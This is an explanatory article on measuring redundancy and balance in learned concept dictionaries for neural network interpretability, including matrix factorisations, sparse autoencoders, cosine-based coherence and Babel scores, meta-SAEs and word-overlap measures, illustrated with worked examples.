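# Redundancy and balance in learned concept dictionaries: how to measure whether extracted concepts are distinct

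## Concepts as entries in a learned dictionary

A concept dictionary is a set of directions that researchers extract from the internal numbers of a neural network. Each direction is meant to stand for something a person could name, such as "long hair" or "running". Researchers can add a few of these directions together in the right amounts to approximately reconstruct the numbers the network computes for a photograph or a sentence, and then describe the network's internal state by listing the entries they used. If five entries all stand for "dog", the list contains fewer distinct concepts than its length suggests. If one entry accounts for nearly all of the reconstruction, the others add little to the description. Researchers call the first problem redundancy and the second a lack of balance.

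### Activations and the factorisation X ≈ UV

Each layer of a neural network produces a vector of numbers, called its activations. A single position in that vector, called a neuron, seldom matches one nameable thing. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) attributes this to superposition, in which a language model represents more concepts than its activation vectors have dimensions, so several unrelated concepts share each neuron. A concept may still correspond to a direction in the space of activations, which is a particular weighted mix of neurons. A dictionary is a collection of these directions.

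To find them, a researcher runs n inputs through the network, records the activation vector of one layer for each, and sets these vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix X. If each vector has d numbers, X has d rows and n columns. The task is then to find two smaller matrices whose product comes close to X:

X ≈ UV

U is the dictionary. It has d rows and k columns, and each column is one concept vector. V has k rows and n columns, and each row holds the concept activations of one concept vector, the numbers saying how strongly that concept is used for each input. Written out for a single input j, the factorisation is a weighted sum:

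xⱼ ≈ v₁ⱼu₁ + v₂ⱼu₂ + … + vₖⱼuₖ

Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2024) used this layout in *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* to study image-captioning models. For a word such as "dog", they gathered the images for which both the model's caption and a human caption contained the word. They took the model's internal vector for each image at the point where it produced "dog", and factorised the matrix of these vectors into 20 concepts. The resulting dictionary divides "dog" into concepts that include black dogs, puppies and hot dogs.

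The order of a dictionary's columns is arbitrary, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, so anyone comparing two dictionaries must first pair up their entries. The length of a concept vector is also arbitrary unless the extraction method fixes it, because doubling the vector and halving its activations leaves the product unchanged. More generally, for any invertible k × k matrix R, the matrices UR and R⁻¹V have the same product as U and V, so they reconstruct X equally well from different concept vectors. Because reconstruction alone can't determine which dictionary to use, each extraction method adds a constraint, which largely determines what sort of concepts it finds.

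### The constraint behind each method

Early concept-based explanations needed a person to supply the concepts. For example, someone would collect pictures of stripes and train a linear classifier to find the direction that separated their activations from those of random pictures. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, a method that removed this hand labelling. ACE cuts the images of one class into segments at three resolutions, passes each segment through an image classifier, and groups the resulting activation vectors with k-means, which looks for k centres so that each vector is close to one of them. After ACE discards outliers, each group of segments, such as tyres or police logos, serves as a concept. Ghorbani and colleagues also stated an early requirement of distinctness, which they called coherency: examples of a concept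 should resemble one another and differ from examples of other concepts.

Ding, Li and Jordan (2008) wrote k-means clustering as a matrix factorisation in *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations*. The columns of U are the cluster centres, and each column of V contains a single 1, in the row of the cluster to which that input belongs, and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying U by a column of V returns the centre of that input's cluster, so the summed squared distance from inputs to their centres, which k-means minimises, equals ‖X − UV‖². K-means therefore represents each input with exactly one concept, always at the same strength. A long-haired dog at play has to count as either long-haired or playing, unless some cluster happens to represent the combination.

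In *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) replaced ACE's clustering step with matrix factorisation. Their framework, ICE, gives graded concept scores instead of ACE's binary membership. It also lets a researcher multiply the factors back together, feed the result to the rest of the network and see how much the predictions change. They ran ICE with k-means, principal component analysis (PCA) and non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF).

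PCA requires concept vectors to have unit length and be orthogonal to one another (UᵀU = I), but it lets activations be positive or negative. The first vector points in the direction of greatest variance and each later one in the direction of greatest remaining variance, so adding a concept doesn't change the earlier ones. For data centred on their mean, no other choice of k concepts gives a smaller squared error. However, a negative activation subtracts a concept, which can be hard to interpret. For example, it is often unclear what subtracting "long hair" from a dog would mean. PCA may also miss a concept that is always present, such as the dog's head in a set of dog pictures, because it adds little to the variance.

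NMF allows no negative numbers in either factor, so each input becomes a sum of parts that cannot cancel one another. Changing k changes the whole set of concept vectors. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) adopted NMF partly because ACE allows each segment to belong to only one cluster. CRAFT works on image crops and, in convolutional networks, averages the activations over all positions in the crop, so that a concept does not depend on where in the crop it appears. For a new image, the method keeps the dictionary fixed and solves for the non-negative concept activations that best reconstruct the image's vector. NMF requires X to have no negative entries, which is true in many image classifiers because the layer ends in a ReLU, a function that replaces every negative number with zero.

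*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) presents the extraction steps of ACE, ICE and CRAFT, along with sparse autoencoders, as a single problem. In this formulation, every method minimises the squared error of the factorisation and differs only in its constraint, so a researcher can score all their dictionaries with the same measures.

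NMF requires non-negative data, but researchers who study transformers, the networks behind current language models, usually read the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output, and its entries can have either sign. Semi-NMF allows this by requiring only the activations to be non-negative, while the concept vectors can have any sign. Ding and colleagues derived it by relaxing k-means, replacing the single 1 in each column of V with any non-negative numbers. Their algorithm starts from a k-means clustering, adds 0.2 to every entry of V, and then alternates between two steps. It first finds the best U by ordinary least squares with V fixed. It then multiplies each entry of V by a non-negative factor with U fixed, which keeps V non-negative. They proved that the error never rises and that the procedure converges to a stationary point, which need not be the best factorisation.

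Parekh and colleagues applied semi-NMF to concept extraction in multimodal models and added a penalty on the sum of the activations, since they expected only a few concepts in any one image. They also capped the length of each concept vector at 1. Without the cap, the optimiser could lower the penalty just by shrinking the activations and lengthening the vectors to match. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, reports that research applying this family of factorisations to network activations has mostly used semi-NMF, because plain NMF would need preprocessing that may distort the data.

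A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rebuild activations from a few concept vectors drawn from a large dictionary. Where the other methods solve for V directly, an SAE computes it with a learned function, the encoder. In the form that Zhang and Wang give, the activation of concept i on an input with activation vector x is

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)ᵢ

and the decoder then rebuilds the vector as

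x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₘ(x)dₘ

where b and c are learned offsets. The decoder vectors d₁ to dₘ are the columns of U, and the values fᵢ(x) fill V. Every concept in an SAE consequently has two vectors. Its encoder vector, a row of W, helps decide when the concept is active, while its decoder vector is the direction it adds when active. Nothing forces the two to point the same way, so a claim that two SAE concepts overlap has to specify which vectors it compares.

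Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the activations. The most direct penalty would count the active concepts, but that count does not change when an activation shifts slightly, so it provides no gradient for training. The standard SAE therefore penalises the sum of the activations, and it holds the decoder vectors to unit length for the same reason as the cap in semi-NMF. A common variant, the top-k SAE, keeps the k largest activations for each input and sets the others to zero. The dictionary is normally overcomplete, meaning it has more concept vectors than the activation space has dimensions. This suits superposition, but the concept vectors therefore cannot all be at right angles to one another.

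SAEs come from a different tradition than ACE and its successors. Barez and colleagues trace them to sparse coding, which neuroscientists developed in the 1990s to explain how the visual cortex represents images. In the autumn of 2023, two groups applied SAEs to language models. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes SAEs trained on activations from several sites inside a model. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic applied one to a one-layer transformer in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023).

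The two traditions don't share a notation. For example, in ICE, U is the error left after the factorisation, but in CRAFT it holds the activations. Researchers also call a concept vector an atom, a latent or a feature.

| Work | Factorisation as written | Concept vectors | Concept activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parekh and colleagues | Z ≈ UV | columns of U | rows of V |
| Ding and colleagues | X ≈ FGᵀ | columns of F | columns of G |
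| ICE, by Zhang and colleagues | V = SP + U | rows of P | columns of S |
| CRAFT, by Fel and colleagues | A ≈ UWᵀ | columns of W | columns of U |
| The 2023 framework of Fel and colleagues | A ≈ UVᵀ | columns of V | columns of U |
| Barez and colleagues, on NMF | H ≈ WA | columns of W | rows of A |

### Three places where concepts can overlap

A concept vector has no label, so Parekh and colleagues interpret it by looking at the five images that activate it most and by decoding it into words. They decode it with the model's last step, which scores every word in the vocabulary by multiplying that word's vector with the concept vector. The highest-scoring words, excluding fragments and words like "the", are the concept's grounded words. Two concepts can therefore be similar in their vectors, in the inputs that activate them, or in the words and images that explain them.

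An invented example shows how these differ. Suppose that a layer's activation vectors have only three numbers each, and that a researcher has factorised the layer's activations for four photographs of dogs, A to D, into three concepts.

| Concept | Concept vector | Activations on A, B, C, D | Grounded words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long hair | (1, 0, 0) | 2, 1, 0, 0 | furry, shaggy |
| Small | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0, 0, 2, 1 | tiny, puppy |
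| Playing | (0, 0, 1) | 1, 3, 0, 0 | running, puppy |

Photograph A has the activation vector 2 × (1, 0, 0) + 1 × (0, 0, 1) = (2, 0, 1). "Long hair" and "small" have similar vectors, about 37 degrees apart, but no photograph activates both and they share no words. "Long hair" and "playing" have vectors at right angles and different words, but exactly the same photographs activate them. "Small" and "playing" also have vectors at right angles, and no photograph activates both, but both decode to "puppy".

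Two perpendicular vectors can decode to the same word when the word's own vector lies between them. If the vector for "puppy" is (0, 2, 2), it scores 1.2 with "small" and 2 with "playing". Similar vectors can also decode to different words. If the vector for "tiny" is (0, 3, 0), it scores 1.8 with "small" and 0 with "long hair". Images behave differently from words because the researcher picks them by activation. The same photographs would illustrate "long hair" and "playing", and someone who looked only at the pictures could easily take them for one concept.

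When concepts always occur together, no method that learns from reconstruction alone can reliably separate them without additional assumptions, according to *From Approximation to Emergence*. The example supports this. We could replace "long hair" and "playing" with the vectors (2, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 3), which are simply photographs A and B. The new dictionary rebuilds all four photographs just as exactly, and it needs one active concept for each of A and B where the old one needed two, so a penalty on activations would favour it. The new pair are never active together, but their vectors are now 45 degrees apart, so they overlap in direction instead of in the inputs that activate them.

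For this reason, a single check can miss a lot. Barez and colleagues suggest looking for duplicates in an SAE by comparing the directions of its decoder vectors, and using how often two concepts fire together as complementary evidence. Neither check would catch "small" and "playing", which overlap only in their words.

### Two senses of "balanced"

Parekh and colleagues use "best balance" to describe a dictionary whose concepts both help a reader understand new images and differ from one another. A dictionary can easily meet one of these criteria without the other. Twenty copies of a vector for "dog" would fit every picture of a dog, but nineteen of them would add no information. A set of random directions would probably differ widely without describing anything.

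Zhang and Wang use the related word "imbalanced" for a different property, that a small group of concepts accounts for an outsized share of a dictionary's total activation. The invented dictionary is used fairly evenly, since the activations of its three concepts add up to 3, 3 and 4 over the four photographs. Splitting "playing" into two identical vectors, each with half the activation, would give totals of 3, 3, 2 and 2. These totals are still fairly even, although one entry is now a duplicate. A dictionary can also be imbalanced when its concepts have nothing in common, for example if one of them accounts for nine tenths of the activation.

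Dictionary size connects the two faults. Zhang and Wang's ideal is a one-to-one match between dictionary entries and concepts. A dictionary with more entries than the layer has concepts cannot meet this ideal, because the surplus entries must either stay inactive or repeat concepts that other entries cover. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) counts these two outcomes separately. It classes an entry as dead if it is effectively unused, and as duplicated if its decoder vector points in nearly the same direction as another's. It removes dead entries before searching for duplicates, so no entry counts as both.

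## The view that distinct concepts should point in different directions

When a dictionary has two entries for one concept, their vectors usually point in nearly the same direction. Many researchers therefore judge distinctness by angles alone. On this geometric view, two concepts are fully distinct when their vectors are perpendicular, and less distinct as the angle between them shrinks. The basic score is the cosine of that angle, called cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. For SAEs, *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* compares decoder vectors because these carry the meaning of the concepts.

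### How duplicates distort an explanation

Researchers often rank concepts by how much each one contributes to a prediction. If a classifier labels a photograph "Dalmatian", and a concept for spots has an importance of 0.6 and a concept for grass has 0.4, spots rank first. If the dictionary instead contains two identical vectors for spots, each with half the activation, each has an importance of 0.3 and grass ranks first. The classifier and the reconstruction are the same, but someone who reads only the top entry would conclude that the classifier relies mainly on the background. Adding the two importances would restore the right order, but the reader would first need to know that the entries are duplicates.

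The same problem affects methods that prune a dictionary by importance. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) scores each concept in an SAE by multiplying its activation by the sensitivity of the language model's prediction error to the concept's direction, then keeps the smallest set of concepts that accounts for 90% of the total score. If an SAE split a concept evenly between two identical entries, each would get half the score, and both could be pruned even if a single entry for that concept would have been kept.

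This argument assumes that concepts whose vectors point in similar directions have the same function. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this on OpenAI's GPT-2 Small in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They inserted individual concepts from an SAE with 1,536 entries into one with 768. Concepts whose highest cosine with any entry of the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 tended to reduce the reconstruction error, which suggests that they added information the smaller SAE lacked. Concepts above 0.7 tended to increase the error, because the combined dictionary counted the same information twice. Among pairs with a cosine above 0.5, the similarity of the vectors explained 87% of the variation in how similarly the two concepts activated. However, Leask and colleagues set the threshold at 0.4 for SAEs trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B, so no single cosine marks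 a duplicate in every model.

Perpendicular concepts are also easier to change one at a time. If a researcher moves a network's activations a distance t along one concept's vector, the reading along another concept's vector changes by t times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is zero when they are perpendicular. For this reason, *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) penalises overlap between decoder vectors during SAE training, while *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) penalises overlap between one concept's encoder vector and another's decoder vector.

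### Scoring a whole dictionary

A dictionary of k concept vectors has k(k − 1)/2 pairs, and there are several ways to combine their cosines into one number. We can compare these methods on three unit vectors in a plane: "dog" at 0 degrees, "puppy" at 10 degrees and "grass" at 90 degrees. The cosine is 0.98 between "dog" and "puppy", 0.17 between "puppy" and "grass", and 0 between "dog" and "grass".

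The table also includes scores for a larger dictionary of 1,536 entries, which lists each of 768 perpendicular directions twice. GPT-2 Small's activation vectors have 768 numbers, so no larger set of directions could all be perpendicular to each other.

| Measure | How to compute it | "Dog", "puppy" and "grass" | 768 directions, each listed twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise cosine | Average the cosines of all pairs | 0.39 | 0.0007 |
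| Mean highest cosine | Find each vector's highest cosine with any other, then average these | 0.71 | 1 |
| Coherence | Take the highest absolute cosine of any pair | 0.98 | 1 |
| Babel function of order 2 | Add up one vector's absolute cosines with two others, and take the highest such sum | 1.16 | 1 |
| Stable rank | Divide the sum of the squared singular values by the largest of them | 1.5 | 768 |
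| Effective rank | Take the exponential of the entropy of the singular values | 1.97 | 768 |

The mean pairwise cosine in the small example is (0.98 + 0.17 + 0)/3, or about 0.38. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) uses this measure, with absolute values, to choose how many concepts an SAE should activate per input. On synthetic data with known features, the mean was lowest when the SAE activated the true number. The measure works well there because activating the wrong number makes many vectors overlap slightly. It is poor at finding duplicates, because a vector with one duplicate has only one high cosine among thousands of low ones. The doubled dictionary scores 0.0007, although half of its entries are redundant. In 768 dimensions, 2,000 random directions would have a mean absolute cosine of about 0.029, over forty times as high.

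The mean highest cosine finds such duplicates easily, because it looks only at each vector's nearest neighbour:

(1/k) × Σᵢ maxⱼ≠ᵢ |uᵢ · uⱼ|

In the small example, the measure is the average of 0.98 for "dog", 0.98 for "puppy" and 0.17 for "grass". *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) uses this average to measure composition, in which an SAE merges separate concepts such as "red" and "triangle" into a single "red triangle" entry. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses the same formula to measure how tightly the true features of a synthetic dataset are packed together. A high value can therefore mean either that the dictionary has redundant entries or that the network fits many concepts into few dimensions. The measure also gives the same score to a vector with one close neighbour as to a vector with a hundred.

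These cosines need to be compared with a baseline from random vectors. *SynthSAEBench* notes that the typical cosine between random vectors is proportional to one over the square root of the number of dimensions. In 768 dimensions, 2,000 random vectors would have a mean highest cosine of about 0.13, but the same score would be high in a space with many more dimensions.

Coherence depends on only one pair, so a single duplicate among thousands of perpendicular vectors raises it to 1. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, object that coherence can be misleadingly high for this reason, and use the Babel function as well. For a chosen number r, called the order, the Babel function is

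μ₁(r) = the highest value of Σⱼ∈S |uᵢ · uⱼ| over every vector uᵢ and every set S of r other vectors

At order 1 the function equals the coherence. At order 2 "puppy" has the highest sum, 1.16, from cosines that round to 0.98 and 0.17. Higher orders distinguish a vector with one duplicate from a vector with many. The doubled dictionary scores 1 at every order, because each vector has one duplicate and is perpendicular to everything else, whereas a vector with ten exact duplicates would score 10 at order 10. But the score is still the largest sum for any single vector, so one cluster of near-duplicates can hide that the other concepts are distinct.

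Stable rank and effective rank estimate how many dimensions the dictionary's vectors substantially occupy. Both are calculated from the singular values of U, which measure how far the vectors, taken together, extend along a set of perpendicular axes. The small example has singular values √2 and 1. Its stable rank is the sum of their squares divided by the larger square, or (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5. For the effective rank, we divide each singular value by their sum to get shares of 0.59 and 0.41, whose entropy is 0.68, and e^0.68 is about 1.97. Both ranks would be 2 if the vectors extended equally far in both directions of the plane. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) apply the two ranks to concept dictionaries in *Archetypal SAE*, and *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) treats higher values as a sign of more diverse concepts. That reading is risky because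 a dictionary with a high rank can still contain duplicates. The doubled dictionary has the highest ranks possible in 768 dimensions, whereas 2,000 random vectors would have a stable rank of only about 290. A low rank does show that the concepts are concentrated in a few dimensions.

Researchers also disagree about whether to keep the sign of the cosine. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* defines coherence with signed cosines, while Costa and colleagues use absolute values. The choice makes no difference in the small example, where no angle is above 90 degrees. Adding a fourth vector directly opposite "dog" lowers the signed mean cosine from 0.39 to −0.14, which suggests a more varied dictionary, but raises the absolute mean to 0.52, which suggests a more redundant one.

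Whether to use absolute values depends on the factorisation. PCA allows negative activations, so a vector and its opposite are interchangeable and the absolute value is appropriate. In semi-NMF and SAEs, activations cannot be negative, so opposite vectors can represent different concepts, such as long hair and short hair. *Sparse but Wrong* nevertheless uses absolute values for SAEs. Its reason is that an SAE with the wrong number of active concepts mixes positive and negative amounts of other features into each vector. Both kinds of mixing move the vectors away from right angles, but they could cancel out in a signed average.

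Angles also depend on how we measure length in activation space, so a dictionary can be nearly perpendicular under one measure and less so under another. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the ordinary product u · v with uᵀ(UUᵀ)⁻¹v, which shrinks lengths along the directions in which the dictionary extends furthest. In the small example, this widens the angle between "dog" and "puppy" from 10 to 14 degrees and that between "dog" and "grass" from 90 to 97.

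### Whether overlap hides which concepts are active

A separate argument for perpendicular vectors comes from sparse coding, the study of how to represent signals with a few entries from a large dictionary. Suppose an activation vector is the sum of a few concept vectors. An explanation of the activation should include exactly those concepts, but overlap between concept vectors can make this impossible.

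Suppose "dog" is the vector (1, 0), "grass" is (0, 1), and both are active with strength 1, so the input is (1, 1). A simple way to find the active concepts is to take the dot product of the input with each concept vector and pick the highest scores. "Dog" and "grass" each score 1, but "puppy", which is inactive and has the vector (0.98, 0.17), scores 0.98 + 0.17 ≈ 1.16. This score is the Babel function of order 2, the most that two active concepts of strength 1 can add to the score of a third. A better search method couldn't identify the active concepts either, because 1.02 × "puppy" + 0.82 × "grass" ≈ (1, 1) fits the input equally well and also uses two concepts.

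Low coherence rules this out. Let μ be the coherence, and let s concepts be active, each with strength 1. The reading of an active concept starts at 1, and each of the other s − 1 active concepts can lower it by at most μ. The reading of an inactive concept starts at 0, and each of the s active concepts can raise it by at most μ. Every active concept is therefore sure to outscore every inactive one if

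1 − (s − 1)μ > sμ

which rearranges to

s < (1 + 1/μ)/2

A single round of readings needs a stricter limit when the active concepts differ in strength, because a strong concept can mask a weak one. If the weakest active concept is half as strong as the strongest, 1/μ in the formula becomes 1/(2μ).

Methods that take several steps do better. *Sparse Bayesian Learning via Stepwise Regression* (Ament and Gomes, 2021) reviews two of them. Orthogonal matching pursuit picks the concept with the highest reading, recomputes the activations of all the concepts picked so far, then searches again in the part of the input they leave unexplained. Basis pursuit looks for the exact reconstruction with the smallest sum of absolute activations. In the early 2000s, Joel Tropp and other theorists proved that both methods find the right concepts whenever s is below (1 + 1/μ)/2, regardless of the concepts' strengths.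 They also showed that, under this condition, no other combination of s or fewer concepts reproduces the input.

This result makes low coherence desirable well beyond interpretability. Weiss and Zoubir (2018), in *A Compressed Sampling and Dictionary Learning Framework for WDM-Based Distributed Fiber Sensing*, describe low coherence as a general requirement for recovering signals from few measurements. Their dictionary consists of light pulses with slightly different delays, which overlap heavily, so they add a step to reduce the interference between them. Costa and colleagues apply the requirement to SAEs. A standard SAE computes all its activations in one pass, and the theoretical guarantee that one pass will work holds only if the dictionary has low coherence.

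When activations can be negative, overlap between concepts can also make them large. For example, "grass" equals 5.76 × "puppy" − 5.67 × "dog", two large amounts that almost cancel. In *The Sample Complexity of Dictionary Learning*, Vainsencher, Mannor and Bruckstein (2010) limit this effect with the Babel function. If its value B at order s − 1 is below 1, an input of length 1 has a best reconstruction from s concepts in which the absolute activations add up to at most s/(1 − B). They use this limit to bound how much worse a dictionary can perform on new inputs than on its training data. Semi-NMF and SAEs already prevent this cancellation because their activations are non-negative.

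#### The lowest possible coherence

An overcomplete dictionary cannot have a coherence of zero. The engineer Lloyd Welch published a lower limit in 1974. For k vectors of length 1 in d dimensions, with k greater than d,

μ ≥ √((k − d) / (d(k − 1)))

To see why, put the cosines of all pairs into the k × k matrix UᵀU, which has 1s on its diagonal. The vectors have only d dimensions, so at most d eigenvalues are nonzero. The eigenvalues add up to k, so their squares add up to at least k²/d. This sum of squares equals the sum of the squared entries of the matrix. Subtracting k for the diagonal entries and dividing by the number of remaining entries, k(k − 1), gives a minimum for the average squared cosine. The largest squared cosine is at least this average.

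A dictionary reaches the Welch bound only if every pair of vectors has the same absolute cosine. Three vectors in a plane reach it at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, with a coherence of 0.5. For 2,000 vectors in 768 dimensions, the bound is about 0.028, so every pair in a dictionary that reached it would be nearly at a right angle.

At a coherence of 0.028, the recovery condition allows up to 18 active concepts, but some SAEs activate more. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, trains SAEs with 20,480 concept vectors on 1,280-dimensional activations, with an average of 64 active concepts per input. The Welch bound for a dictionary of this shape is 0.027, so even if the vectors were perfectly spread out, recovery would be guaranteed for only up to 18 active concepts. A guarantee for 64 would need a coherence below 0.008, which no dictionary of this shape can have.

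Trained dictionaries are also far from perfectly spread out. A single pair of vectors 56 degrees apart is enough to produce a coherence of 0.56, at which the condition allows only one active concept. The limit drops to one as soon as any two vectors are within about 70 degrees of each other. Tropp's more precise condition, μ₁(s) + μ₁(s − 1) < 1, doesn't help, because a single pair with a cosine of 0.56 makes both terms at least 0.56 when s is 2. The worst-case guarantee therefore doesn't apply to the dictionaries that people train, except with methods such as k-means that use one concept per input anyway.

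Random vectors do somewhat better. Vainsencher and colleagues prove that most random dictionaries have a low Babel function in high enough dimensions. For 2,000 random vectors in 768 dimensions, the coherence would be about 0.18, which allows three concepts to be active at once. But learned concept vectors are not random, because related concepts tend to have related directions.

Recovery can still succeed when the guarantee is empty, because the condition assumes that every overlap pushes the readings in the most harmful direction at once, which is rare. In Ament and Gomes's numerical experiments, their own stepwise methods still performed well when dictionary entries were correlated. An SAE can also adapt its encoder to the overlap. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) points out that a concept's best encoder and decoder vectors would coincide if all concepts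 were perpendicular. In the SAE it examines, the average cosine between a concept's encoder and decoder vectors is 0.57, and the two vectors differ more for concepts that overlap more with others.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) works with groups of concept vectors instead of pairs. It assumes that the squared length of any combination of a few concept vectors stays within a fraction δ of what it would be if the vectors were perpendicular. The cosine between two different groups, after the directions they share are removed, is then at most 2δ/(1 + δ), or 0.18 if δ is 0.1. Such conditions can hold for more active concepts than coherence allows, but nobody can check every group in a dictionary of thousands of vectors.

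Costa and colleagues question whether the whole dictionary needs low coherence. They built MP-SAE, an SAE that picks one concept at a time and subtracts its contribution before picking the next. What remains is perpendicular to the concept just picked, so a near-duplicate of that concept would explain little of it. On images of handwritten digits, with 1,000 concept vectors and sparsity set at 10, MP-SAE learned a dictionary with a higher Babel function than the standard SAEs did, but the concepts it used for the same image overlapped less. They report the same pattern for large vision models. On this evidence, the requirement for low coherence applies most directly to concepts that are active together and to encoders that work in one pass.

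### Rebuilding one concept from several others

A concept can be redundant even if its vector is not close to any other vector. Suppose that "Einstein" is an equal mix of four perpendicular vectors for "scientist", "German", "famous" and "astronomy". Its cosine with each of them is only 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees, but the four vectors together rebuild it exactly. With sixteen vectors in the mix, each cosine would be 0.25.

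The Babel function adds up these cosines and gives "Einstein" a sum of 2 at order 4. However, a vector that has a cosine of 0.5 with four copies of a single vector also gets a sum of 2, and those copies can reconstruct only a quarter of its squared length. To tell the two cases apart, we have to try reconstructing each vector from the other four.

Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, an SAE whose training data are the decoder vectors of another SAE. The original SAE had 49,152 entries for GPT-2 Small, and the meta-SAE used 2,304 entries to rebuild each decoder vector from about four meta-vectors. It explained 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors. The best four of 2,304 random directions would capture only about 5% of a random vector's squared length in 768 dimensions, so the original dictionary has much shared structure. The 55% figure depends on the size of the meta-SAE, since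 one with 49,152 entries could copy the dictionary.

The pieces were often meaningful. The meta-SAE broke an "Albert Einstein" concept into meta-vectors for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. To test this more widely, Leask and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4o-mini descriptions of the meta-vectors behind a concept and asked it to pick the matching concept from five descriptions. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 concepts, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-vectors also resembled the concept vectors of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 entries. Replacing the meta-vectors with the most similar vectors from smaller SAEs, and retraining the encoder, made the reconstruction only slightly worse. Much of the large dictionary therefore consists of combinations of concepts that a small one already contains.

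Leask and colleagues blame the sparsity penalty and give an example with three colours and three shapes. Six concept vectors, one for each colour and each shape, can describe any coloured shape, but each input then needs two active concepts. Nine vectors, one for each combination, need only one active concept per input, so the sparsity penalty favours them in a large SAE. If the six basic vectors are perpendicular and each combination mixes its colour and shape equally, "red triangle" has a cosine of 0.5 with each of the four combinations that share its colour or shape. The mean highest cosine is therefore 0.5 for the nine vectors, compared with 0 for the six. A meta-SAE with the six basic vectors could reconstruct all nine combinations perfectly.

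Changing the training can reduce this sort of redundancy. Bussmann and colleagues designed the Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size and requires each to reconstruct the input without the larger ones. This encourages the smallest dictionary to keep general concepts. On Gemma 2 2B, each decoder vector's highest cosine similarity to another was, on average, considerably lower in the Matryoshka SAE than in standard SAEs. An analysis of its decoder vectors with meta-SAEs also suggested less composition.

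Levinson instead trains the SAE and the meta-SAE together, and penalises the SAE whenever the meta-SAE can easily rebuild one of its decoder vectors. For the decoder vector dᵢ and its reconstruction d̂ᵢ, the penalty is

pᵢ = exp(−‖dᵢ − d̂ᵢ‖²/σ²)

where σ² sets how quickly the penalty falls as the reconstruction gets worse. It is close to 1 for a vector that the meta-SAE rebuilds well and close to 0 for one that it cannot rebuild. A penalty on pairwise cosines would treat "Einstein" and its ingredients as only moderately similar, whereas this one targets the combination directly.

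Levinson tested the method on GPT-2 Large with nine settings of the penalty. At the best setting, the average correlation between pairs of concepts, measured by which words they were active on, fell by 7.5%. Levinson also had a language model judge how well a written description of each concept predicted its activations. The average score rose from 0.230 to 0.248, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This gain is small and uneven, with only 51.6% of the matched concepts improving. In one of the clearer cases, the ordinary SAE had a single concept for the word "too", while the new one separated "too hot" from "me too".

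The penalty raised reconstruction error by 9.3%. At its strongest setting, it raised the error by 13% to 20% and made the concepts' activity more correlated than it was without any penalty. Levinson's explanation is that a strong penalty also forces apart vectors whose similarity reflects real structure in the data.

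## The view that distinct concepts should mean different things

People understand a concept vector through the words and images that go with it, so another way to judge distinctness is to compare them. On this semantic view, two concepts are redundant if a reader would describe them in the same way, even if their vectors are perpendicular. Parekh and colleagues (NeurIPS 2024) took this approach with image-captioning models. Their method, CoX-LMM, builds a separate dictionary for each word they want to study, such as "dog". They expect each concept in the dictionary to capture something different about dogs, and so to decode to different words from the others. They measure redundancy by counting the words that concepts share.

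### How to compute word overlap

In the main experiment, CoX-LMM extracted a dictionary of 20 concepts for "dog" from 3,693 internal vectors of 4,096 numbers each. To get a concept's grounded words, Parekh and colleagues decode its vector and take the 15 highest-scoring tokens (words or pieces of words). They then keep only English words of at least three letters and drop very common ones.

Let Tᵢ be the set of grounded words of concept i, and |Tᵢ| the number of words in it. The overlap of concept i is the share of its words that another concept also has, averaged over the k − 1 other concepts:

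overlap(i) = (1/(k − 1)) × Σⱼ≠ᵢ |Tᵢ ∩ Tⱼ| / |Tᵢ|

A dictionary's word overlap is the average of these values over all k concepts. It is 0 if no two concepts share a word, and 1 if all the concepts have the same words.

An invented dictionary with three concepts shows how this works:

| Concept | Grounded words | Share also in "black dog" | Share also in "brown dog" | Share also in "hot dog" | Overlap |
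|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black dog | black, dark, dog | – | 1/3 | 0 | 0.167 |
| Brown dog | brown, dog | 1/2 | – | 0 | 0.25 |
| Hot dog | bun, mustard | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

The dictionary's word overlap is (0.167 + 0.25 + 0)/3, or about 0.139.

Unlike cosine similarity, the measure is asymmetric. The word "dog" makes up a third of one list but half of the other. The difference can be much larger when one list is short. If one concept has only the word "puppy" and another has "puppy", "tiny", "small", "young" and "cute", the shares are 1 and 0.2. Lists vary in length because the filter removes more tokens from some concepts than others. If it removes all 15 of a concept's tokens, the formula divides by zero, and the researcher has to decide how to score that concept.

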